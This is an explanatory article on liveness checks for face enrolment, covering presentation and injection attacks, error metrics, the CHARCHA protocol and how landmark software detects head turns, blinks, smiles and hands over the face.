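# Liveness checks that ask for physical actions before a face is enrolled

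## What must a check establish before it accepts a face as the user's own?

A liveness check tests whether the face on a camera comes from a living person who is present at that moment. Online services run these checks before enrolment, when they store a face as a user's own so that they can later generate videos of it, search for it or recognise it. Some checks only analyse the picture. Others ask the user to do something on camera, such as turn their head, smile or squint, and use software to judge whether they did it.

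A service that makes videos of any face its users register must establish that the face in a submitted picture belongs to the person submitting it. Otherwise, someone could upload a real photo copied from a stranger's public profile, and the service would make videos of a person who never agreed to appear in them. Face matching, which compares two face images to decide whether they show the same person, doesn't solve this problem. A bank can match a selfie against a passport photo, but the video service has no passport photo, and if it asks for a second picture, the uploader can copy another one from the same profile. Rijo (2026) makes the general point in *Explaining liveness detection* that a matcher determines only whether an image resembles a stored one, not whether it came from a human being.

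### Four claims that come apart

Before accepting a face as the user's own, a check may have to support four claims: that a living person is in front of the camera, that this person is responding now, that nobody has altered the picture, and that the face belongs to the person enrolling. These are easy to mistake for a single claim because an honest user satisfies all four, but attackers satisfy only some of them.

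| Who or what is on camera | Living person there | Responding now | Picture unaltered | Own face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Printed photo, or recorded video on a tablet | no | no | yes | no |
| Live operator wearing a swapped face | yes | yes | no | no |
| Live operator in a silicone mask | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Robot with a lifelike face | no | yes | yes | no |

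In a presentation attack, someone holds something false, such as a photo, a tablet or a mask, up to a real camera. The camera accurately films the object in front of it. A recording played on a tablet is enough to pass a check that only looks for movement, but the person in the recording will not respond when the service asks the user to turn left.

A live operator who can follow the check's instructions is a harder case. Face-swap software replaces the face of a person in a video with another person's while keeping the first person's movements. When the attacker turns left as asked, the video shows the victim's face turning left on the attacker's shoulders. Face reenactment software makes a still image of one person move as another person moves, so an attacker can nod and make the victim's photo nod too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Seeing is Living?* that both techniques combine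 a picture of the target with a "driving" video. A swap takes the identity from the picture and everything else from the video, while reenactment takes only the motion from the video.

An attacker can display the result on a laptop screen in front of a phone's camera, which is a presentation attack, or feed it to the service in place of the camera's picture, which is an injection attack. On a computer, attackers usually inject video through a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a webcam. The main international standard for testing presentation attack detection does not cover injected video, but a European specification, CEN/TS 18099, now defines how to test against it, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026).

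*RoboFake* (Chen and Xu, 2026) defines an attack in which someone passes off a physical robot face, driven by speech and expression software, as a human. The attack is still mostly hypothetical, because Chen and Xu did not build such a robot and the robot faces available today do not look human. But it shows that a check could confirm that the video is unaltered and the face is responding without establishing that a living person is present.

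The video service does not need to establish every claim in the table separately. If a living person with a bare face is present and responding, and the picture is unaltered, then the face in it is that person's own, and the service can enrol it without knowing anyone's name. This reasoning fails if the picture has been altered, and face matching cannot make up for that, because a face swap made from the victim's photo is built to match that photo. The check therefore depends mostly on establishing that the picture is unaltered, and asking the user to turn their head does little to establish that directly.

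Even a check that gets all four claims right can enrol someone wrongly, because a user acting under threat is still alive, responsive and showing their own face. *Threats and Security Considerations*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists a less overt case, in which a person submits identity evidence to an attacker posing as a potential employer. Its suggested remedies, such as training staff to notice distress and sending a notice to a validated address, are outside what a camera check does.

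### Where services enrol faces, and whom a mistake harms

When someone enrolls another person's face in a video generator, the victim is the person who appears in the videos. *Secure & Personalized Music-to-Video Generation via CHARCHA* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents CHARCHA, a protocol from Carnegie Mellon University and MIT that asks users to perform random actions on camera. It was designed to stop them from making harmful or disturbing content with other people's likenesses.

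Other services, such as YouTube's likeness detection, search for fakes of a person and need that person's face to do so. Someone who enrols a stranger's face there can use the service to search for that stranger. The stranger loses privacy, and if the service also takes removal requests, people who posted genuine videos of the stranger may lose them.

Account recovery works differently. Google's selfie video, for example, stores guided head movements at enrolment and compares later recordings with them. An attacker who gets into someone's account for five minutes can enrol their own living, responsive, unaltered face and use it to get back in later. No liveness check will catch this, because all four claims are true, so the service has to establish separately that the person enrolling owns the account.

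Identity checks for banking, government benefits and border control usually start with a document. The user photographs it, the phone reads its chip if it has one, and the service compares a selfie with the portrait. NIST gives the example of an injection attack that uses a deepfake video to impersonate the person on a stolen driver's licence. This harms the licence's owner and whoever pays out on the false identity. Age checks on websites often use a selfie too. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) examined 15 providers on adult sites in Europe and found that 10 support estimating age from a selfie. A child trying to pass such a check can use any face that looks adult, and the child is the person at risk.

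### From reading a word to giving a performance

A challenge-response test asks a remote user for something unpredictable and judges the reply. The best-known kind on the web is the CAPTCHA, which does not involve faces. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, define it as a program that can generate and grade tests which most people pass and current computer programs fail. They wanted to keep out programs like those used in a November 1999 poll on the website Slashdot, which asked for the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT wrote a rival one. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Yahoo used one of the CAPTCHAs von Ahn and colleagues designed, which showed a distorted word and asked the user to type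 it. The idea dates from 1996, and the search engine AltaVista had a working version a year later, according to Guerar, Verderame and colleagues (2021) in *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All*.

The 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA measures the success of a person or program as the probability that the test accepts it, taken over the random choices on both sides. A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people have success above β, and if any program with success above η would amount to a solution of a problem that AI researchers agree is hard. With α = 0.9, β = 0.8 and η = 0.1, at least nine in ten people pass more than 80% of the time, and a program that passes more than 10% of the time would solve such a problem. The attacker may know everything about the test except the verifier's random choices.

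Repeating a test helps only if people already pass it more often than programs do. A program that passes 10% of the time passes two tests in a row 1% of the time, and von Ahn and colleagues showed that repetition can widen any gap between people and programs, however small, until the two are almost fully separated. But if a check only tests whether the head turned, and a live face swap passes as reliably as a genuine user, asking six times separates them no better than asking once.

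The gap between people and machines closed for distorted text. Google announced in 2014 that AI could read even the hardest variant with 99.8% accuracy, and moved to analysing users' behaviour instead. The inventors had expected AI to eventually solve most problems that could be stated precisely, and they regarded each solution as progress for the field.

Uzun, Chung and colleagues (2018) noted in *rtCaptcha* that services by 2018 let users log in by blinking or smiling at a phone. Their system had the user read a text CAPTCHA aloud on camera, then compared the face and voice with those of a registered user. It assumed that an attacker could not produce the target's face and voice in real time. Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Deepfake CAPTCHA* that this assumption no longer holds, because a human attacker can read the text while software converts the voice.

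A human attacker can understand the instructions, so telling humans from computers is the wrong goal. The check should instead test whether the attacker's software can render a convincing performance. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed asking a suspicious caller to move the head to an oblique angle, press on the nose or turn around, on the grounds that these actions are easy for a person and very hard for a deepfake model to generate. Yasur and colleagues built a version for voice calls that requires the reply to sound realistic, keep the caller's identity, contain the requested task and arrive in time. The identity test compares the caller before and during the task, which stops an attacker from briefly switching off the fake.

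Liveness checks are harder to grade than text CAPTCHAs, where the program that distorts a word already knows the answer. Software can confirm that the head turned, but another model or a human has to judge whether the face is real, and a model will make mistakes of its own.

### Active and passive checks, and how to count their mistakes

An active check asks the user to do something, such as turn the head or blink. A passive check only analyses the images. It may look for the interference pattern of a filmed screen, the way skin scatters light, or the faint colour changes of a pulse. Active checks mainly help establish that someone is responding now, since a recording cannot respond to a new request. Passive checks help establish whether living skin is in front of the lens and whether anyone has altered the picture. Rijo reports that large consumer services prefer passive checks because they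 are faster and reject fewer legitimate users. NIST recommends using both kinds of check against injected video.

Active and passive checks both compare a score with a threshold, which can err in two directions. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks wrongly accepted as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users wrongly rejected as attacks. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a check that combines both approaches. The check accepted two of 72 live face swaps, an APCER of 2.8%, and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions, a BPCER of 11.1%. These figures are rough because the test had only six volunteers. A stricter threshold would have caught more swaps but rejected more genuine users.

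So neither error rate means much without the other. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 passive algorithms for NIST. They report APCER with BPCER held at 1%, which suits airport gates, and BPCER with APCER held at 1%, which suits bank accounts. With BPCER held at 1%, four algorithms caught every printed and replayed photo. Errors rose for every algorithm when the testers zoomed in to hide the paper's edges and the holder's hands, which suggests that some had been relying on them. On one attack type that NIST kept secret, the best algorithm missed 13% of attacks. The evaluation did not cover active checks or injected video.

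AUC (area under the curve) measures a detector's performance without setting a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine sample, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Firc and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.878 while users held still, so the detector would correctly rank a random pair of attack and genuine sessions about 88% of the time.

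A detector with a good AUC can still be useless as a check, because a service has to set a threshold and most fakes may fall below it. Chen and Xu ran six deepfake detectors on video of a physical face robot, and all six tended to score the robot as more suspicious than real people, with an AUC of at least 0.81. They then set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of genuine frames in a standard collection of face videos. At that threshold, one of the six, EfficientNet-B4, flagged only 6.4% of the robot frames, an APCER of nearly 94%.

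## How does CHARCHA ask for and score physical actions?

CHARCHA (Computer Human Assessment for Recreating Characters with Human Actions) films a user performing randomly chosen actions, grades each one, and then enrols the user by training an image generator on frames from the same recording. Agarwal and colleagues presented it in 2024 in a creative AI session at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It was the security component of a system that turns songs into music videos.

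### Why a music-video generator needed a check

The system starts from an MP3 file. Speech-recognition software transcribes the lyrics with their timing, a second model estimates the emotion of the music, and a language model uses both to write scene descriptions. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, then draws the scenes, and the system blends each one into the next in time with the music.

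Agarwal and colleagues wanted listeners to appear in their own videos, so they fine-tuned the generator on seven webcam pictures of the user. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the large model unchanged. The same add-on works with several versions of the generator, so the seven pictures are enough to put the user into a pencil sketch, a cartoon or a photorealistic scene.

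The training would work just as well on seven pictures of somebody else. Mehul Agarwal, who led the research with his sister Gauri Agarwal, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU and MIT Join Forces To Combat Deepfake Threats* (March 2025) that the project began when the team realised anyone could scrape pictures from the internet and make realistic content without consent. People were already sharing LoRAs of celebrities on Civitai, the website where the team got its own style models.

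A user could also do harm unintentionally. The finished system occasionally produced nudity, often during quick transitions between images, even though the prompts discouraged it. Someone who enrolled a colleague's face as a joke could have ended up with an explicit video of that colleague.

### The test from start to finish

A test runs as follows.

1. The software works out where the user's head is in front of the camera and saves a picture of the face in a neutral position. This takes no more than 2 seconds.
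2. It picks an action at random and displays it. The user has 10 seconds to perform it, while the software checks the movement in real time, scores it out of 10 and saves a picture when the user succeeds.
3. The user gets 5 seconds to prepare for the next action. The software picks six actions in all and never repeats one.
4. To pass, the user must score 6 out of 10 on all six actions.
5. A user who fails may retake the test once. After a second failure, the service will not generate videos of that face.

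With five gaps between six actions, a complete test lasts 2 + 60 + 25 = 87 seconds. This is consistent with the university's announcement, which gives about 90 seconds, and is near the top of the 60 to 90 seconds that Agarwal and colleagues give. A user who needs the retake spends about three minutes on camera.

The pass mark applies to each action separately, so a user fails if any one score is too low. A user who scores 10 on five actions and 5 on the last fails with 55 points out of 60, while a user who scores 6 on all six passes with 36. This stops an attacker who can fake only some of the actions from using high scores on those to offset low scores on the rest, but honest users who find one action difficult may also fail.

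Agarwal and colleagues do not define what earns a point. The ten-second window and ten-point scale suggest one point for each second in which the software detects the requested action, so a user could lose four seconds to a slow start and still pass. The score might instead measure how closely the movement matched the request. They report setting the pass mark by experiment but do not give the scores that led them to choose 6 rather than 5 or 7. Either way, the score measures movement. The software checks the actions with MediaPipe, a library that locates points on the face in each frame, and Agarwal and colleagues describe no separate test of whether the face is real.

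Carnegie Mellon names three of the actions: turning the head from left to right, squinting, and smiling with teeth. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the set in a figure and describe it in the text as a variety of facial expressions and head poses. They count seven actions in the figure's caption but mention a list of nine in their account of the study. They may have dropped two after the study's first phase, which was partly meant to find out whether people were comfortable with the actions, but they do not confirm this. The number affects how unpredictable the test is, because drawing six actions leaves out only one from a set of seven but three from a set of nine.

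Agarwal and colleagues also do not say whether a refusal blocks the face or only the account, though their wording implies the face. To block a face, the service would have to store biometric data on everyone it refuses and compare new users with it. It might also lock out someone who had never visited the service, because an attacker had tried to enrol their photo. If the service blocks only the account, an attacker can open another one to get around the limit of two attempts.

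### The pictures from the test become the training data

If the service ran this test and then invited the user to upload portraits for training, an attacker could pass with their own face and upload a stranger's pictures. The service would then enrol the wrong person even though the liveness check had worked. The service could compare the uploads with the recording, but that would add a face matcher with errors of its own.

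CHARCHA avoids the problem by having no upload. The software trains the LoRA on the neutral picture from calibration and the six pictures from the actions, so the enrolled face must have appeared on camera performing the actions. This is the best idea in the protocol, and it does not depend on how well the scoring works. It is also why CHARCHA needs no passport photo or name. The protocol links the face in the videos to the face in the test without establishing who the user is, although Agarwal and colleagues call it a facial identity verification protocol.

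This is a real obstacle to casual misuse, since a teenager can no longer simply submit a folder of a classmate's profile pictures. But an attacker with face-swap software needs only one public photo to run a live swap on a consumer graphics card, as Firc and colleagues point out. If such a swap passed the test, CHARCHA would save seven varied pictures of the victim and train on them. Because the design blocks uploads, altered video is the main remaining way to enrol someone else.

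The design is also meant to make better videos. Agarwal and colleagues argue that seven pictures with different expressions and poses capture more of a person than the three selfies that Meta's "Imagine Me" feature collects, so the videos resemble the user more. They did not test this by comparing the results with training on three selfies. Still, using the pictures as training data gives honest users a reason to put up with the test and perform the actions properly, because a half-hearted smile could affect their videos.

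Training on the test images also restricts which actions the protocol can use. Other checks ask users to cover part of the face with a hand, but images of a partly covered face are poor material for learning what somebody looks like. Expressions and head turns suit both testing and training, so the protocol will tend to use them even if other actions are harder for face-swap software to handle.

Mehul Agarwal told Carnegie Mellon that CHARCHA does not rely on external privacy policies and gives people more control over their likeness. This is true of enrolment, because nobody can enrol someone else by uploading a photo. But the service then holds seven pictures of the user and a model trained to reproduce them. Agarwal and colleagues do not say how long it keeps either, so users still depend on its policies for that.

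### How often honest users would fail

Suppose that an honest user passes each of the six actions with probability 0.95 and that the results are independent. The probability of passing all six is then 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735, so more than a quarter of honest users would fail the first test. The service refuses a user only after two failed tests, which would happen to an honest user with probability (1 − 0.735)² ≈ 0.070. The probability of passing within two tests is therefore 0.930.

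| Chance of passing one action | Chance of passing the first test | Chance of passing within two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.531 | 0.780 |
| 0.95 | 0.735 | 0.930 |
| 0.98 | 0.886 | 0.987 |
| 0.99 | 0.941 | 0.997 |

The 0.95 pass rate is also an assumption, since Agarwal and colleagues do not publish one for any action. The table shows how much the results depend on it. To accept 99 out of 100 honest users within two tests, the service would need a pass rate of about 98.3% on each action.

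In practice, failures would probably cluster, because a dim room, a badly placed webcam or a pair of glasses affects every action in a session. In an extreme case, 95% of users would pass every action every time and the other 5% would never pass any. The average pass rate for one action would still be 0.95, but 95% of users would pass the first test and the retake would help nobody. The service would refuse 5% of users, close to the 7% it would refuse if failures were independent, but it would refuse the same people on every visit instead of a random few.

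Someone with facial paralysis may be unable to smile with teeth, and someone with a stiff neck may be unable to turn it far enough. If the pool holds seven actions, a random six will include the one a user cannot perform 86% of the time. If the retake draws a fresh set, the user has only a 27% chance of avoiding that action in at least one of the two tests. With a pool of nine, the chance is 56%. Agarwal and colleagues designed the protocol to be accessible to consenting humans, but they do not mention an alternative for users who cannot perform one of the actions.

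The retake also helps attackers, because an attack that passes one test 10% of the time passes at least one of two tests 19% of the time.

### What the study measured

Agarwal and colleagues tried the protocol on 16 participants in three phases. In the first, each participant chose one of the nine actions and performed it for 10 seconds. The researchers wanted to learn whether people were comfortable with the actions and to set the scoring thresholds and time limits. The second phase was the actual test, with six actions of 10 seconds each.

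In the third phase, participants tried to break the test. Some performed several actions at once, which could satisfy several different prompts if the software checks only that the requested movement is present and not that other movements are absent. Others wore sunglasses or head coverings, blocked the webcam, or held someone else's picture in front of it. None of the attempts that Agarwal and colleagues list involved face-swap software.

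Agarwal and colleagues report no pass rates for any phase, so the study gives neither an APCER nor a BPCER. It is unclear how many honest participants passed, or whether anybody got through with a photo. Participants answered a survey after the test, and the paper summarises their answers in a chart but does not discuss them in the text.

With only 16 participants, even a perfect result would have left a lot of uncertainty. If each had tried to break the test once and failed, the data would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with attacks that succeed up to 17% of the time. Similarly, if the true rate at which honest users pass within two tests were 93%, there would be a 31% chance that all 16 participants passed. The participants also improvised with whatever they had to hand, which is weak evidence about attackers who prepare.

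The study measured how well the generated videos resembled the participants. For seven of them, Agarwal and colleagues trained a LoRA on the pictures from the test and generated a video in a photorealistic style, using the same prompts each time. They then used software to detect faces in the frames and a face matcher, VGG-Face, to compare those faces with the pictures from the test. On average, 81% of frames showed the participant's face, 11.1% showed no face, and roughly 8% showed a face that the matcher did not recognise as the participant's. Among the frames that contained a face, the matcher recognised the participant in 92%.

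Agarwal and colleagues do not report how often the matcher accepted one participant's video as showing another, so some of the 92% may be due to a lenient matcher. They also compared the pictures and the videos with CLIP, a model that scores how alike two images are overall. The scores ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 over a minute of video, which they take as evidence that the generator neither copied its training pictures nor lost the person's likeness. They put this comparison in an appendix because CLIP scores can disagree with human judgement.

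Good resemblance is evidence that the seven pictures are useful for training, but not that the check is secure, because the generator would reproduce a stranger's face just as faithfully if one got through. Good resemblance also makes each wrongful enrolment more harmful.

The most important figure missing from the paper is the share of live face swaps that CHARCHA accepts. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their plans for future work, which include strengthening the protocol against tools such as DeepFaceLive, which swaps faces in live webcam video. They also write that CHARCHA ensures users cannot misuse other people's likeness, but this claim is too strong because they had not tested the protocol against the obvious attack.

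Firc and colleagues later tested DeepFaceLive against a similar check, which asked for a two-second hold followed by a median of six random actions. They did not test CHARCHA, and the low acceptance rate they found does not apply to it. Their check also ran deepfake detectors, and Agarwal and colleagues describe none in CHARCHA.

### The claim about micromovements

In Carnegie Mellon's announcement, Gauri Agarwal makes a stronger claim about the software, saying that it examines "micromovements" to tell a user who is really there from a simulation. If this meant that the software looks for involuntary signs of life, such as tiny tremors or the natural timing of a blink, it would be running a passive check alongside the active one, and it might catch some fakes that follow instructions perfectly.

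The paper describes no such component and never mentions micromovements. Its software checks whether the user performed the displayed action. The two accounts may refer to the same thing, since detecting a squint involves tracking small movements around the eyes. But tracking those movements doesn't show that a living face produced them, because face-swap software keeps the operator's movements, including many of the small ones. The team may also have added such a component after writing the paper. Nobody has published a test showing that CHARCHA can use micromovements to distinguish a person from a simulation.

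The university also claims that CHARCHA stops pre-recorded video and still images. This is more plausible for a test with random prompts, but the third phase of the study could have produced a figure to support it and did not.

### From research protocol to product

The Agarwals built CHARCHA into a startup, Koyal, which had opened to the public by September 2025 (Lindahl, 2025). Koyal turns songs, podcasts and other recordings into videos, and its clients include Universal Music and the Indian label T-Series. Users can go through CHARCHA to create a personalised avatar that appears in their videos, or they can use characters that the software invents.

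Lindahl calls the protocol patented, but MIT Media Lab's *CHARCHA* page says the patent is pending. Neither gives a patent number. A patent has to explain how an invention works, so the filing could show what a point is worth and what the micromovements are.

Later descriptions have been promotional. In its launch post on the site of the startup investor Y Combinator, Koyal calls CHARCHA a "Character Captcha protocol" and promises that it uses a person's likeness only with verified consent. Neither the post nor the pages from the two universities give error rates. No one appears to have published a security evaluation of CHARCHA since the original paper.

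A wrongful enrolment can now do more harm. On Product Hunt's *Koyal* page, the founders tell users that once the software has trained a character, they can reuse it in later videos. One mistake could therefore put a stranger's face in any number of films, and neither founder mentions a further check when a user starts a new one.

CHARCHA can also check only the faces that enter through it. Koyal's users can add their own assets when they design a film's settings, and the company does not explain in its launch post whether these may include pictures of people. It also does not explain what happens when a user describes a real person in words and asks for a character who looks like them.

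## How does software recognise that an action was performed?

Software that checks for a squint or a head turn reduces each webcam frame to landmarks, which are numbered points on the face or hand. It computes a measure from their positions and compares it with a threshold. CHARCHA and the check that Firc and colleagues built at Brno University of Technology both do this with MediaPipe, a library from Google.

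Drtil's *Detection of Facial Deepfakes Using Interactive Liveness Tests* gives the thresholds for an earlier version of the Brno check. The user has ten seconds to cross the threshold for each action. Agarwal and colleagues do not publish CHARCHA's thresholds.

| Action | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the head | Angle of the turn | above 30° |
| Close the eyes | Height of the eye divided by its width | below 0.2 |
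| Open the mouth | Height of the mouth divided by its width | above 0.5 |
| Cover the face | Share of the face's rectangle behind the hand | at least 30% |

### From a frame to a set of points

*Real-time Facial Surface Geometry from Monocular Video on Mobile GPUs* (Kartynnik, Ablavatski and colleagues, 2019) describes the face model in MediaPipe. A small, fast detector searches the whole frame for a face and returns a rectangle around it, along with a few points such as the eye centres and the tip of the nose. The software rotates the rectangle until the eyes are level, cuts it out and scales it to 256 by 256 pixels. A second network then places 468 points on the face and estimates the probability that the cut-out contains a face. For the next frame, the software cuts out the area where it last found the points, and runs the detector again only if that probability drops too low.

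On 1,700 test photos, the model's points were off by an average of 3.96% of the distance between the eyes, or about 2.4 pixels if the eyes are 60 pixels apart on a webcam picture. When 11 trained people marked the same 58 photos by hand, they differed from one another by 2.56%. The model also estimates how far each point is from the camera, but it learned depth only from computer-generated faces, and Kartynnik and colleagues warn that these estimates are not accurate measurements.

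Because the network handles each frame separately, the points jitter slightly even when the user sits still. Kartynnik and colleagues reduce this jitter with a version of the 1 Euro filter, which smooths a point heavily while it is almost still and lightly while it moves fast. Smoothing by the same amount at all speeds would either leave the jitter in or flatten a quick blink. Firc and colleagues use the same kind of filter.

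The model was built for effects such as virtual make-up, where it helps that the network estimates the points on any hidden part of the face from the rest. This can cause problems in a liveness check. If a user wears dark sunglasses, the network may still return a full set of eye points, and the software would compute an eye measure from them although the eyes were never visible to the camera.

### Head turns

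Three angles describe the position of a head. Yaw is a turn to the left or right, pitch is a nod up or down, and roll is a tilt towards a shoulder. To recover them, the software takes a few landmarks and a standard 3D model of a head, and searches for the rotation that would make the model's points land where the landmarks are in the picture. In symbols, it chooses the rotation R and position t that minimise

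Σ ‖uᵢ − π(R·Xᵢ + t)‖²

where Xᵢ is a point on the 3D head, uᵢ is the matching landmark in the picture and π is the projection through the camera's lens. Drtil solves this with five landmarks.

A simplified case with only the eyes and nose shows how software can recognise a head turn. Suppose a standard head has eyes 64 mm apart and a nose tip 25 mm in front of them. When the head turns by 30°, the nose tip moves sideways by 25 × sin 30° = 12.5 mm, and the eyes appear 64 × cos 30° = 55.4 mm apart. The ratio of these two distances is 0.226, and in this model only a 30° turn produces it.

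But real heads differ from the standard one. If a user's nose tip is only 20 mm in front of their eyes, the same turn gives a ratio of 0.180, which the software reads as 25°. That user would have to turn almost 36° to pass a 30° threshold. Fitting more points across the face reduces this error but introduces another. *Fine-Grained Head Pose Estimation Without Keypoints* (2017) reports that when the points were located exactly, using fewer of them gave more accurate angles, because expressions move some points without the head turning. When software had to estimate where the points were, using more of them sometimes made the angles more accurate and sometimes less.

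*Bengal-HP_RU* (2026), a collection of head-pose photos, used the same method to label its photos. The calculation sometimes returned a mirrored solution, which the software had to flip back, and the angles were unreliable for unusual head positions. One person therefore checked the labels by eye and corrected them.

*STAG-Net* (Lindamulage, Mohottala and colleagues, 2026) replaced the standard head with a small neural network that learns the angles from examples. With landmarks from a different, 68-point detector, its average error was 3.51° on a collection of photos it had not trained on, and 2.39° when the training and test photos came from the same collection but showed different people. An error of that size matters little when a user turns well past 30°. At extreme angles, the bigger problem is landmark detection, which Lindamulage and colleagues found limits the poses the software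 can handle more than the angle calculation does. A check that asked for a full profile might therefore lose the face as the user complied.

### Blinks and squints

Soukupová and Čech (2016), in *Real-Time Eye Blink Detection using Facial Landmarks*, introduced the most common measure of whether an eye is open. It uses six points around the eye. Points p1 and p4 are the corners, p2 and p3 are on the upper lid, and p6 and p5 are directly below them on the lower lid. The eye aspect ratio (EAR) is

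EAR = (|p2 − p6| + |p3 − p5|) / (2|p1 − p4|)

which is the average gap between the lids divided by the width of the eye. Take an eye 30 pixels wide. If the lids are 12 pixels apart at both places, the EAR is (12 + 12) / (2 × 30) = 0.40. If the eye is closed and the points on the two lids are 1.5 pixels apart, it is (1.5 + 1.5) / 60 = 0.05. These are typical values, since open eyes in Soukupová and Čech's test images averaged about 0.4 and closed ones about 0.05. With a threshold of 0.2, the software counts this eye as closed once the gap falls below 6 pixels.

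The eye aspect ratio (EAR) stays the same when the user moves closer to the camera or tilts their head sideways, but it changes when they turn their head. When the head is turned 40°, the eye appears only 77% as wide. A nearly closed eye with an EAR of 0.18 is then measured as 0.23, so the software counts it as open.

Small landmark errors matter more for eyes than for head turns because the distances are shorter. *Blendshapes GHUM* (Grishchenko, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports that a newer version of MediaPipe's face model misplaces points around the eyes by an average of 2.39% of the distance between the eyes. If every lid point were off by that much in the direction that narrows the eye, the EAR would fall by about 0.1. An eye that normally measures 0.40 would still count as open, but one that measures 0.25 would count as closed.

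Soukupová and Čech found that a fixed threshold of 0.2 also fails when people smile, because smiling narrows the eyes. This is a problem for a check that asks for both a squint and a smile, as CHARCHA does. A threshold loose enough to accept a gentle squint may also mistake a broad smile for a squint, while a strict threshold would force the user to shut their eyes. The software could tell the two actions apart by also measuring the mouth.

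A blink lasts 100 to 400 milliseconds, which is 3 to 12 frames at 30 frames per second. To separate blinks from smiles and long closures, Soukupová and Čech trained a classifier on 13 consecutive EAR values, from the frame in question and the six on either side. It did much better than the threshold on videos of people who smiled, yawned and turned their heads. The Brno check processes only about 15 frames per second, so a short blink covers one or two of them. On a poor connection that delivers five frames per second, a 100-millisecond blink would fall between frames half the time.

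Very small faces cause mistakes too. One of the two landmark detectors that Soukupová and Čech tried confused open and closed eyes when the eyes were less than 20 pixels apart. Both detectors tended to report open eyes when they failed, so a failure is more likely to reject an honest user who blinked than to accept someone who did not.

### Smiles and open mouths

Software can detect an open mouth with the same kind of ratio. A mouth 50 pixels wide passes Drtil's threshold when it opens more than 25 pixels. Detecting a smile requires a different distance, such as the one between the corners of the mouth. The software has to divide this by something that does not change with expression, such as the distance between the eyes. Otherwise, if a user moved 20% closer to the camera, their mouth would appear 25% wider.

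Grishchenko and colleagues built a more general tool for animating cartoon characters with a person's own face. It describes an expression with 52 coefficients between 0 and 1, each standing for one basic movement, such as opening the mouth or raising the left corner of it. The face is then

b = b₀ + Σ wᵢ(bᵢ − b₀)

where b₀ is the neutral face, bᵢ is the face with movement i at its maximum and wᵢ is the coefficient. A coefficient of 0.5 for the left half of a smile moves those points halfway. The software works backwards, using a small network to estimate the coefficients from 146 landmarks. A check can then require the smile coefficients to exceed some value, and the Brno check uses both these coefficients and landmark distances.

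The researchers tested how well the landmarks captured each movement on 520 short videos, ten for each of the 52 movements. Three annotators judged whether the landmarks followed the expression, and in 96% of the videos at least two said they did. If a check asked for six such movements and failures were independent, the landmarks would miss at least one in 22% of sessions. A smile is probably easier to capture than the average movement in the set, so a real check should do better.

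Different combinations of coefficients can produce almost the same face, so one smile may register as a strong smile and a similar one as a weaker smile plus some cheek movement. Grishchenko and colleagues avoided scoring the coefficients directly for this reason, and a check that sets a threshold on one coefficient has the same problem. However, the left and right sides of the face have separate coefficients. If the software accepted the higher of the two, someone with paralysis on one side could pass by smiling with the other.

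Recognising a one-sided action, such as a wink, depends on the face model allowing the two sides of the face to move separately. Kartynnik and colleagues note that one widely used older model seems unable to represent a face with exactly one eye closed, because its main eye component closes both eyes together. A check built on that model could not reliably recognise a wink.

Landmarks also follow the lips rather than the teeth. A check that asks for a smile with teeth, as CHARCHA does, would have to infer whether the teeth are showing from the gap between the lips or examine the image itself.

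### Hands over the face

To confirm that a user has covered part of their face, the software has to find the hand as well. *MediaPipe Hands* (Zhang, Bazarevsky and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-step method like the one for faces. Hands are harder to find than faces because they lack the strong contrast of eyes and mouths and their fingers bend in many ways, so the first network looks only for palms. It reached an average precision of 95.7%, a score that combines how many palms it found with how many of its detections were correct. The second network places 21 points on the knuckles, fingertips and wrist.

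The software then works out which part of the picture the hand occupies and how much of the face it covers. If the rectangle around the face measures 200 by 260 pixels, it contains 52,000 pixels, and the hand has to cover 15,600 of them to reach 30%. This overlap is measured in two dimensions, so a hand held halfway between the face and the camera covers as many pixels as a larger hand pressed against the cheek.

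The hand model does worse on hands unlike those it learned from. Its real training images of complex gestures came from only 30 people, though Zhang and colleagues added 6,000 varied photos and 100,000 computer-generated images. *Automated Patient Positioning with Learned 3D Hand Gestures* (2024) tested it on clinical images, where its hand detection was 57.6% accurate, against 99.8% for the researchers' own detector. *Train, Test, Re-evaluate* (2026) found that it missed many gloved hands and had to estimate the points on the others from their outlines. These figures probably overstate the errors in a face check, since a user enrolling at a desk will rarely wear gloves.

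Kartynnik and colleagues trained their face model on about 30,000 phone photos from around the world and altered some of them to imitate noisy cameras and bad lighting. But they report a single average error for all their test photos, which could hide large errors for a small group, such as people with facial differences.

### Setting the threshold and making the user hold the pose

A fixed threshold doesn't account for differences in users' faces or sitting positions. If the webcam is to one side of the screen, for example, a user facing the screen might already have a yaw of 10°. With a fixed threshold of 30° in each direction, they have to turn another 20° one way but 40° the other. Software that records the neutral pose first can subtract the 10° and ask for the same movement on both sides. CHARCHA and the Brno check both begin with a neutral pose, but neither team explains whether it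 adjusts the thresholds for each user. Firc and colleagues set their thresholds beforehand using recordings of one person, who wrote the thesis behind the study.

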